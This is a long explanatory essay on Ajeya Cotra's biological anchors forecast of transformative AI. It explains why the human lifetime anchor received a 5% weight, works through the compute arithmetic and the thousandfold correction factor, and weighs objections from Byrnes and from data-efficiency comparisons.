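# Why the biological anchors report gave the human lifetime anchor only a 5% weight

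## The report, its six hypotheses and what a 5% weight means

The biological anchors report is a long draft forecast of when artificial intelligence might change the world as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released it in 2020 as *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

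The lifetime anchor, the comparison with a single human life, involves the least computation of the six. By Cotra's estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations between birth and the age of about 32, an amount that a large company could easily have bought in 2020. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of about 5%. It implies the earliest arrival of transformative AI of the six, so a reader who gives it more weight than Cotra did will expect the technology sooner.

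Cotra worked on the draft mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, as she recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), and posted it on the forum LessWrong that September after an internal review. It grew out of conversations with two technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though Cotra warned readers not to take it as the view of either man, or of the funder. In the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked people not to circulate the charts on their own. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself in November 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) told its newsletter readers.)

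Open Philanthropy funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, and the forecast could affect how it spent its money. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra explained which finding would have changed its plans. If there was a good case that the chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, the funder could move money to AI from other causes and place quite specific bets, because it would probably already know the companies and methods that mattered. If there was no plausible story for transformative AI arriving in the next 30 years, slower investments, such as work with high-school students, would have looked better. Open Philanthropy was therefore most interested in the early end of the forecast, which includes the lifetime anchor.

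Cotra traced AI forecasts based on biology to Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others in the 1990s, who estimated the brain's computing power and then the date when a machine of equal power would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. They tended to expect human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this too early, because a computer powerful enough to run a mind is of no use until someone finds the right program, and finding it also takes computation. In most of her report, she tries to estimate how much computation that search would take.

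### The question and its terms

Cotra defines "transformative" by economic effect. The world economy currently doubles about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half. To make this measurable, she asked in which year an AI project might be able to obtain the computation to train a *transformative model*, a single trained AI model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it throughout the economy. The research group Epoch AI quotes this question in a 2022 explainer. Cotra did not insist that the change would come from a single model. Several specialised systems might get there first, and a shortage of training data might delay everything, but forecasters can at least estimate the cost of one large training run.

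Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate, like the car's speed. The totals forecasters work with vary so widely that they count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

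Cotra first estimated how much computation the training run would need with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when that much would be affordable, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and better algorithms. The weights on the six hypotheses apply only to the first estimate.

Tom Davidson, who later extended the framework in a report for Open Philanthropy, explained fairly exactly what "with the methods of 2020" means. The 2020 training requirement is the smallest amount of computation with which experts in 2020 would have succeeded, given about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. This allows for some engineering and trial and error, but not for decades of new ideas.

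Every weight is therefore conditional on 2020 algorithms, which is easy to forget when comparing the report with later events. Cotra expected the requirement to fall as researchers improved their methods, possibly to below 10^23 FLOP. If better algorithms later let developers do with one operation what took ten in 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP would count as 10^27 FLOP on the scale used for the weights.

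Combining the two halves of the model, Cotra estimated a probability of roughly 15% for transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a summary for lay readers, added a probability of about 80% by 2100. Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the report in 2022, wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He attributed most of the error to the forecast of algorithmic progress, which is in the second half of the model, and not to the weights.

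### From a brain to 10^24 FLOP

The arithmetic behind the lifetime anchor takes one line:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The first number is the estimated computing rate of a human brain, taken from an investigation by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy. In its simplest form, the reasoning is that a brain has up to about 10^15 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to about one FLOP. Carlsmith's range was wide, from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, as Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The second number is the time, in seconds, that an intelligent person takes to grow from infancy to peak productivity, which Cotra put at about 32 years.

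For comparison, DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Cotra took this to be the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. A human upbringing involves about ten times as much computation, which would have cost about $10 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a rate Cotra considered optimistic for 2020.

The lifetime hypothesis combines the anchor figure of 10^24 with the claim that the architectures and learning algorithms of 2020 were about as efficient as human learning, apart from a correction for their relative crudeness. Cotra's correction raised the figure by a factor of about a thousand.

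### The six hypotheses

The table lists the hypotheses from least to most compute required. The central estimates are the medians in Cotra's text, and all are for 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime anchor | Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, after an upward correction. | 10^28 (10^27 before Cotra trimmed the cheapest amounts) | 5% |
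| Short-horizon neural network | Training takes a model on the scale of the brain that can learn from feedback on seconds or minutes of activity. | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | The model computes as much as a brain but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and needs feedback on years of activity. | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | A brain-scale model needs feedback on hours or days of activity. | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
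| Long-horizon neural network | A brain-scale model needs feedback on months or years of activity. | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Training takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | The requirement exceeds anything the six hypotheses predict. | none | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round from the table, while Astral Codex Ten's has the same weights but rounder estimates for the neural networks.

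The three neural-network hypotheses carry 65% of the weight between them, and all three rest on one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second (for text, three or four words). Cotra centred F on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values in a neural network that training adjusts, and she centred it on 3 × 10^14. K and α are constants that describe how many pieces of feedback a network needs as it grows. Cotra drew them from theory and from experiments with existing networks, and put α at about 0.8. With that exponent, a network with ten times the parameters needs a little over six times as many pieces of feedback.

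The remaining term, H, is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. For a model that predicts the next word in a text, feedback is almost immediate. For one that plays StarCraft, it may come only after a ten-minute match, and for one that works on hard mathematics problems, it may take an hour. Cotra set the median horizon at about 32 seconds in the short case, 8.8 hours in the medium and one year in the long. Each is roughly a thousand times the one before, which accounts for most of the seven orders of magnitude between 10^31 and 10^38. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

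For the genome anchor, Cotra used the same formula with a far smaller P, based on the roughly 750 million bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, not among the brains themselves, and perhaps human designers could do the same. But Cotra paired the smaller P with a horizon of 1 to 32 years, so the estimate is close to the medium-horizon one.

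The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. Each is a total amount of compute that doesn't depend on assumptions about the model's size or how it learns. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first nervous systems appeared by about 10^25 FLOP per second, the combined computation of about 10^21 creatures with, on average, the nervous system of a tiny worm. The result is seventeen orders of magnitude larger than lifetime compute. The two anchors differ on whether the computation needed to make a human mind happens during one childhood or over the evolution of the human brain.

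### What the 5% measures

Cotra did not choose one hypothesis and discard the rest. Each of the six is a probability distribution, a curve that spreads its bets over many possible amounts of computation, and the weight is the probability that the true minimum requirement follows that curve. The combined forecast is a mixture. For any amount x, the probability that x would have been enough in 2020 is

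0.05 × L(x) + 0.20 × S(x) + 0.10 × G(x) + 0.30 × M(x) + 0.15 × N(x) + 0.10 × E(x)

where L(x) is the probability that x suffices if the lifetime hypothesis is right, and the other letters do the same for the short-horizon, genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution hypotheses. The last 10% adds nothing at any amount under consideration. In working out dates, Cotra assumed that if the requirement exceeded even the evolution anchor, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

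Giving the lifetime anchor a 5% weight implies far less than a 5% chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough. In Cotra's first version of the lifetime curve, half of the probability lay above 10^27 FLOP. She then removed everything below 10^23 and reduced the probability between there and 10^27, because somebody would probably have succeeded already if so little were needed. These cuts removed about 30% of the original probability and left about 20% below 10^27, which is just under 30% of the trimmed curve. Multiplied by the 5% weight, that gives about 1.5 percentage points for all amounts up to 10^27 FLOP combined, and 10^24 is near the bottom of that range.

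The chance that training takes little compute can be higher than 5%, because the hypotheses' curves are broad and overlap. The short-horizon curve, which has four times the weight of the lifetime curve, also extended into the low range that Cotra trimmed, and lost about 10% of its probability there. By 10^28 FLOP, the lifetime hypothesis contributes half of its weight, or 2.5 percentage points, and the short-horizon hypothesis adds to that. The lifetime curve also has a long upper tail, so part of the 5% falls on amounts of compute far larger than any human upbringing involves.

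Each weight is the probability that a hypothesis gives the minimum compute needed. Cotra's 10% on the evolution anchor is therefore the probability that a training run on the scale of evolution would work and nothing smaller would. She thought the probability that a run of that size or smaller would work was about 90%. Added up from the top of the table, the weights come to 35% for the three hypotheses that need the least compute and 80% for everything up to the long-horizon network.

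Cotra also interpreted the hypotheses broadly. If researchers had trained a transformative model with an amount of computation well within the lifetime range, she would have counted the lifetime hypothesis as correct, even if the method bore little resemblance to a childhood. So proof that machines learn differently from children would not refute the hypothesis unless the difference meant that training needed more computation. In the interview with Filan, she described the choice of weights as the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise" and said that nearly all the criticism she had received was about the weights.

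## From 10^24 operations to a distribution a thousand times higher

Cotra turned the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing into a probability distribution by multiplying three quantities:

brain FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × correction factor

The correction factor is how many times more computation 2020 methods would need than a growing brain performs. Most of the argument over the lifetime curve is about this factor, because the other two quantities are well known or come from a separate investigation.

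### The three quantities

The estimate of the brain's computing rate comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's task performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He put the most trust in a method based on counting the signals between neurons. He estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 nerve impulses arrive at the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each one, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He left out most of what goes on inside a cell because he thought it matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends.

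The length of a childhood matters much less. Cotra noted that the count could start at conception instead of birth, barely changing the total. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, thought that 30 years was far more than necessary, since the smartest 15-year-olds are already better programmers than most adults. But he expected a shorter childhood to reduce the total by less than a factor of ten.

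For the correction factor, Cotra used a skew-log-normal distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude. She set its median at about three orders of magnitude and its standard deviation at about five, with the longer tail on the high side. This gives about an even chance that 1,000 times lifetime compute would be enough, and if it isn't, the requirement could be vastly larger. A symmetrical bell curve with the same standard deviation, centred on 10^27 FLOP, would put about two-thirds of the probability between 10^22 and 10^32 FLOP. Cotra based the width on her beliefs about algorithmic progress.

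### Why a thousand

For the neural-network hypotheses, Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computation per second to run. She expected the correction for training to be larger, for four reasons.

Existing models had learned from far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Neither was transformative, and Cotra doubted that a more capable model would need much less experience.

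Model size also affects training computation in two ways. A bigger network takes more computation for each second of experience, and it needs more seconds of experience because the amount of data it needs grows with its number of parameters. In the neural-network formula, a model that uses ten times the computation per second has about ten times the parameters and needs about six times the data. Training computation therefore rises by a factor of about 60, which Cotra rounded to two orders of magnitude. She took this scaling from the neural-network hypotheses, since the lifetime hypothesis makes no assumption about model size.

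Her third reason came from Paul Christiano's comparison of human artefacts with their natural counterparts, such as solar panels with leaves, cameras with eyes, and dialysis machines with kidneys. As Cotra summarised the results, the human version tends to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. A dialysis machine, for instance, draws a few hundred times the power of a kidney and takes perhaps 10,000 times as much energy to make. Cotra thought that a brain's FLOP/s resembled the energy needed to run something, and that lifetime compute resembled the energy needed to make it. If so, AI should exceed the brain by a larger factor in training compute than in FLOP/s. The evidence is thin. Christiano compared only a handful of devices, mostly on energy, so his results bear only by analogy on the computation a learning algorithm needs.

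The last reason is that evolution may have given babies a rough idea of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how solid objects behave. Even if programmers could easily give a model the same head start, they might need some trial and error, or the model might have to do extra learning at the beginning to catch up. Cotra included only this modest amount of extra computation in the correction factor. If finding the head start takes a very large amount of computation, that is an objection to the whole hypothesis, not a reason to adjust it.

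She did not calculate the factor from these four considerations. "Somewhat arbitrarily, I settled on a median of ~3 OOM [orders of magnitude]," she wrote. She could not easily have done better by adding them up, because they overlap. The computation for a training run is the computation per second of experience multiplied by the number of seconds. If machines are one to three orders of magnitude worse than brains at running and three to five worse at training, the extra two orders can only come from needing more experience, so the artefact comparison largely repeats the point about data.

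With 10^27 FLOP, a model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second could train on 10^11 subjective seconds, or about 100 human lifetimes. So the median's factor of 1,000 corresponds to a machine that does ten times as much computation per second as a brain and needs a hundred times as much experience, about as much as GPT-3 had. That is a moderate correction by the standards of 2020. The amount of experience AlphaStar needed would have justified a factor 100 times larger, and 1,000 is at the bottom of Cotra's range for the cost of making artefacts.

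Cotra treated the evolution anchor differently, which shows how much these choices relied on judgement. She gave that curve the same spread of five orders of magnitude but left its median at the unadjusted figure, even though she believed researchers could improve on natural selection. She left it there partly to keep the report simple and partly as an "easy fudge" to make up for evolutionary computation she might have missed.

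### Why some summaries give 10^28

Multiplying 10^24 by 1,000 gives a median of 10^27 FLOP. But summaries of the lifetime hypothesis often give 10^28, and Cotra herself used that figure when she projected the requirement into later years.

Epoch AI's summary gives both numbers and lists two reasons for thinking 10^27 too low: human artefacts are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts, and a requirement that low is hard to reconcile with an efficient market. But Cotra had already used the artefact comparison to get from 10^24 to 10^27, so it can't also explain the step to 10^28.

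The likely explanation is Cotra's cut at the low end of the curve, though she doesn't spell this out and it is an inference. The cut left 20 percentage points of the original probability below 10^27 and 50 above, so the new median has 35 points on either side. The 35 points below it consist of the 20 under 10^27 and another 15 from above 10^27. The new median is therefore higher than 10^27, at the amount that had 65% of the original probability below it.

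How much more depends on the shape of the curve. On a symmetrical bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the 65% point is almost two orders of magnitude above the middle, which would put the new median closer to 10^29 than to 10^28. Cotra's curve was lopsided and her inputs were rounded, so this calculation is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

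### Byrnes's double-counting objection

Byrnes thought the factor of 1,000 was a mistake, at least for the kind of AI he had in mind. In his article, he assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, simple enough for people to understand, and not yet discovered. He did not fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them. He wanted to know how much computation such an algorithm would need once somebody had found it.

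His main objection is that Carlsmith's estimate already includes the inefficiency of human technology. Carlsmith started with neurons and synapses and estimated how many FLOP a computer would need to do the same job. If digital arithmetic is an inefficient way to imitate living tissue, the 10^15 figure already reflects that. Raising it again because human artefacts are worse than natural ones would count the same inefficiency twice.

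Byrnes illustrated this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts. He assumed that computers perform about 5 billion FLOP per joule, in which case a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times as much as the brain. Suppose somebody then argued that human artefacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than biological ones, and so raised the estimate to 200 megawatts. That would plainly be wrong, because the 200 kilowatts was already the consumption of a human artefact. (A commenter pointed out that graphics chips need roughly a thousandth of the power Byrnes had assumed, and he added a note saying so. The logic of the example doesn't depend on the number.)

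The objection holds if the artefact comparison is about hardware. Computer chips may well use more energy than brains for the same work, but that raises the energy used per operation without increasing the number of operations.

Cotra, however, was using energy as an analogy for computation. On her reading, Carlsmith's conversion expresses how much computation the brain uses, in FLOP, much as one might convert a horse's feed into litres of petrol. How much petrol a human-designed engine would burn to do the horse's work is a separate question. The correction factor addresses that second question, and it concerns the quality of the learning algorithm, which Carlsmith did not try to estimate. He wrote that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". His shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith,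 2020), called creating or training such systems "a substantial further challenge".

Byrnes also answered the argument from data. He wrote that a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as little experience as a brain does. If so, there is no reason for the penalty on training to be larger than the penalty on running, and the two ranges in the artefact comparison become competing estimates of the same number. This follows from his assumptions, but Cotra was asking a different question. Her weights are for the algorithms of 2020 plus a few years of work, and nobody had a brain-like algorithm in 2020. Byrnes acknowledged that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected his assumptions, and wondered whether he should even be using the word "disagree".

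The double-counting objection therefore weakens only one of Cotra's four reasons, the least convincing one. Even without that reason, the evidence that the models of 2020 needed far more experience than people do is enough to justify a large correction.

### Whether the factor could be below one

Byrnes went further and argued that the right factor is probably much less than one, meaning that a well-understood algorithm would need less computation than the brain. A simulation of the brain's neurons has a factor of one by definition. But if engineers understand what the neurons are doing, they can skip simulating them and program the computation directly. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

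Byrnes also gave an example from neuroscience. Some circuits of neurons, called central pattern generators, produce a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating a simple one might mean tracking 30 neurons and their connections, but a programmer who knows the circuit's purpose can replace it with one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ), the formula for a regular wave. He added that silicon chips work perhaps ten million times faster than neurons, which allows methods of calculation that no brain could use.

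Carlsmith's work gives this argument some support. He compared his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether a builder has enough for a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He listed reasons to think the brain is similarly wasteful: neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. He was more convinced by arguments that less compute than his range would be enough than by arguments that more is needed.

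His figures for vision support the same conclusion. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, so it would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match a person who recognises ten images a second. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and the same share of 10^15 FLOP/s is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The network therefore uses a thousandth of the computation or less. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the visual cortex does much more than sort pictures into categories, and the network is still worse than people at generalising to unfamiliar images. But it suggests that an engineered system can use less computation than the brain tissue that does a similar job.

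There are two good replies on Cotra's behalf. First, Carlsmith's range already includes some of the savings Byrnes had in mind, because it is not based on simulating the brain in full detail. At the low end, he allowed one FLOP for each impulse arriving at a synapse, which leaves less to save than the pocket-calculator example suggests. Second, a model that takes little computation to run can still take a lot to train. The correction factor is about training, and the amount of computation EfficientNet-B2 needs to recognise pictures doesn't indicate how much it took to find its parameters.

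Byrnes's argument also depends on engineers understanding the algorithm. One reader objected in the comments that the argument seemed to rest entirely on its assumptions, and asked why anyone should accept that the algorithm is simple enough to understand. Byrnes replied that he claimed only that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. He granted that if the brain's method is a "nightmarishly-complicated" contraption, researchers would have to find a working algorithm by automated search, and its computing needs would be much harder to predict. He also expected the factor to fall below one only after people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

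Cotra's curve gives almost no probability to the outcome Byrnes describes. Most of its probability lies above 10^27 FLOP, and at 10^24 she kept only about a quarter of the original probability. Increasing the 5% weight would mostly add probability to training runs that use at least a thousand times as much computation as a human upbringing. Readers who agree with Byrnes would have to shift the curve toward less computation as well as give it more weight.

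## The argument from how much experience machines needed

Cotra gave two reasons for setting the weight at 5%. One was the market argument that some company would already have trained transformative AI if it were so cheap. The other was that machine-learning models consistently need many more examples to learn a task than a person needs to learn a similar skill.

### Lifetimes of practice

Her evidence came from three systems. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft II, or about 10,000 lifetimes at 32 years each. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 7,000 years of the team game Dota 2, or about 200 lifetimes. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or about 100 lifetimes.

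Counting in lifetimes understates the difference. Professional players of these games train for a few years, not 32, so AlphaStar had something like 100,000 times as much practice as a professional. Likewise, nobody reads without a break from birth to age 32. *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a paper on training small language models, estimates that a child has heard or read 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. GPT-3 was trained on at least 300 times as much, and Cotra still judged it much less useful than a person for almost any job that involves language.

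But the lifetime anchor is about computation, and a model that needs a huge amount of experience can still take little computation to train if it does little per second of experience. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a brain performs while growing up, even though its training text was equivalent to a hundred lifetimes of reading. That is 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each of the 10^11 subjective seconds, about a three-hundredth of Cotra's figure for the brain. So poor sample efficiency is strong evidence against the lifetime anchor only if a transformative model also has to be large.

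### The formula for a brain-sized model

Cotra's neural-network formula combines the two considerations:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs, and each takes H subjective seconds. With K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, a model with her central brain-scale values (F = 10^16 and P = 3 × 10^14) and a horizon of one second works out as follows:

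- P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11.
- Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 pieces of feedback, and so 6.5 × 10^14 subjective seconds.
- At 10^16 FLOP per second, training takes about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

That is 6,500 times the lifetime anchor's original median of 10^27 FLOP, and 650 times the trimmed median of 10^28. The model would need about 650,000 lifetimes of experience. One second is about the shortest possible horizon, roughly the horizon of a model that predicts the next word.

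At 32 seconds, the median for the short-horizon hypothesis, the same inputs give 2 × 10^32 FLOP, about 20 times the median Cotra published. She combined whole probability distributions, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the separate medians. The worked example is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could still be right if either the model were much smaller than a brain or a large model could learn from far less data than the formula requires.

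### A small model with quick feedback

She thought the small model the more plausible of the two. It would run on 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, have about as many parameters, and get feedback on every 1 to 10 seconds of experience. The formula then gives totals well inside the lifetime range:

| Model | F (FLOP per subjective second) | P (parameters) | H (seconds) | Lifetimes of experience | Training FLOP |
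| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-sized | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 | 1 | 650,000 | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| Small, cheapest case | 10^11 | 10^11 | 1 | 1,000 | 10^23 |
| Small, most expensive case | 10^12 | 10^12 | 10 | 70,000 | 7 × 10^25 |

Even the small models would need at least a thousand lifetimes of experience. The lifetime anchor could therefore give the right amount of computation even though these models would learn far less efficiently than a child.

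Cotra doubted that such a small model would be enough. She estimated that a mouse's brain runs at about 10^12 FLOP/s, so a network using no more computation than a mouse's brain would have to be able to transform the world economy. This would make the architectures of 2020 much more efficient than the brains natural selection produced. She had no strong reason to expect that, and it didn't fit the record of other technologies. Carlsmith's comparison of an image-recognition network with the visual cortex is some evidence against her view, but it covers only one narrow task.

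Cotra had doubts about quick feedback because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person in order to replace workers across the economy or speed up research more than tenfold. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes a small adjustment to a network's parameters after each batch of examples, and it had not become dramatically more efficient with data after decades of use. She therefore expected researchers to need meta-learning, in which this slow method trains a model that has its own, faster way of learning. To compare how well two models learn, researchers have to let both of them learn something, so if a skill takes months to learn, each piece of feedback requires months of the model's experience.

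Even modest skills can be expensive to train. Cotra estimated that training a model to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she assumed. She thought this cost explained why nobody had done it. Her estimate assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which makes the model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's.

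Cotra also listed several ways to shorten the horizon. Human raters can reward an action now because they expect it to pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. And some long tasks consist mostly of short ones. For example, a Dota 2 match lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. She thought such methods would take time to develop, and were more likely to bring horizons down to minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

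*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes a partial test of these assumptions using reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards. The agents trained on Dota 2, a set of simple games called Procgen, and a toy task using images of handwritten digits. Computation still rose as a power of model size, with an exponent similar to the one Cotra had assumed. In the toy task, the number of samples needed was the sum of one part that depended only on the task and another that grew with the horizon, which is how far ahead the algorithm counted rewards. A horizon a thousand times longer would therefore require less than a thousand times as many samples, although the experiment left out the problem of rewards that come only rarely.

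Cotra herself made a bigger change in her 2022 update. She wrote that the first transformative models probably don't need to learn new things efficiently, because coding models trained inefficiently on short tasks could speed up AI research so much that more efficient learners would soon follow. This removes the main reason for expecting long horizons. She also lowered her estimate of the necessary model size, though not as far as a mouse brain. She gave significant weight to a new hypothesis, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a human brain, which is close to the 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP case above.

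Alexander was less favourable to short horizons in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He considered the "seconds" version ruled out because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, but weren't yet transformative. However, he was measuring the length of the tasks a trained model can finish, whereas H concerns feedback during training. A model that got nearly all its feedback from predicting the next word might still complete a task lasting hours, and Cotra had listed this kind of generalisation among her reasons for thinking short horizons might be enough.

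### A large model that beats the trend

The other possibility is a brain-sized model that learns from much less data than existing models do. 10^27 FLOP would be enough to train it on 100 lifetimes of experience, but the formula requires 650,000. Researchers would have to cut the data requirement by a factor of 6,500, or 650 with 10^28 FLOP, within two to five years.

Cotra thought this unlikely. She saw no compelling reason to expect transformative tasks to need less data than the tasks researchers had already studied, and knew of no plausible way to improve sample efficiency so much so quickly. In her 2022 update, she wrote that she had still seen little evidence of human-like efficiency. She would change her mind if, for example, a model did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime, or could learn to play an unfamiliar video game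 decently within a few hours.

Cotra disagreed with some people who thought a program called EfficientZero had already reached human efficiency because it learned each video game from a couple of hours of play. EfficientZero spent those hours learning, for example, that the paddle moves from side to side or that touching an enemy is fatal, and then used a search procedure to choose its moves. She guessed that a person would work out the same facts in 15 to 60 seconds.

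### A rule for one family of algorithms

The formula comes from experiments with neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so it doesn't rule out other algorithms that need less data, and brains are proof that at least one exists. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that the rule fitted to GPT-3 was "a very shaky best guess" because human brains follow completely different scaling laws from deep learning, and a future architecture would follow different laws again.

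The reply to Byrnes applies here too, since Cotra's weights are for the methods of 2020. Her doubts about the large model concern whether researchers would find a better method in time, so part of the 5% is a guess about how quickly they would find one, which no experiment with existing networks can settle. Even within the family, the formula is a long extrapolation, since the brain-sized model has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

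In 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded from training more than 400 language models that the best use of a given amount of computation requires data to grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. This means an α of 1 in Cotra's formula, instead of the 0.8 she had used. To test this conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data.

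Changing α to 1 without also changing K would greatly exaggerate the effect. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about seven subjective seconds at the reading speed Cotra used. At that ratio, a brain-sized model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 2 × 10^15 subjective seconds, three times as many as under the old rule. For models with 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, the results of the two rules are within a factor of two of each other.

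Readers of Cotra's update disagreed about whether the new rule should make forecasts of transformative AI later or earlier. If the number of parameters is fixed by analogy with the brain, the rule requires more data, and transformative AI looks further away. More efficient training brings transformative AI closer if the goal is instead to reach a certain level of performance.

One commenter thought the result also undermined the analogy. An animal can't easily double its experience, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful, and an artificial model with plenty of data could be much smaller. Another commenter replied that the smaller model would have to train for longer, so the total computation would be about the same. He thought total computation predicted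 ability quite well in both brains and machines, which is close to the reasoning behind the lifetime anchor.

### What a person already knows

A person who learns a video game in an hour has already spent years moving objects and watching them collide, and even a newborn has a head start from natural selection. One reader of Cotra's update therefore called her EfficientZero comparison unfair, noting that she clearly wasn't comparing the program with a newborn. The same reader wondered how quickly a bilingual toddler would grasp the idea of translation if it had never heard its parents speak to each other.

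Words are also only a small part of what a child takes in. One commenter estimated that the senses receive about a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits over 10^9 seconds. Another pointed out that, by this estimate, a child takes in far more data than any language model of the time was trained on, and asked in what sense people were data-efficient. He guessed that a token holds at most 20 bits, so GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would hold no more than 6 × 10^12 bits, less than a hundredth of the child's 10^15.

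The comparison depends heavily on the unit, but counting sensory data probably doesn't remove the gap, because sights and sounds are highly repetitive and text is a compressed summary of what people have seen and heard. The commenter who proposed the sensory figure also cited Helen Keller, who learned language without sight or hearing, as evidence that those senses can explain only so much of our efficiency. The unit matters less for AlphaStar, because even if all of a professional StarCraft player's general experience of the world were relevant, it would add only decades, compared with 400,000 years.

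### Children and language models since 2020

The gap in word count between children and language models has grown since GPT-3. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that a child hears 10^7 to 10^8 words during early development, while modern language models train on 10^12 to 10^13. But developers chose how much data to use, and a model might have reached a child's level with much less. A fairer test is to give a model no more words than a child hears and see what it learns.

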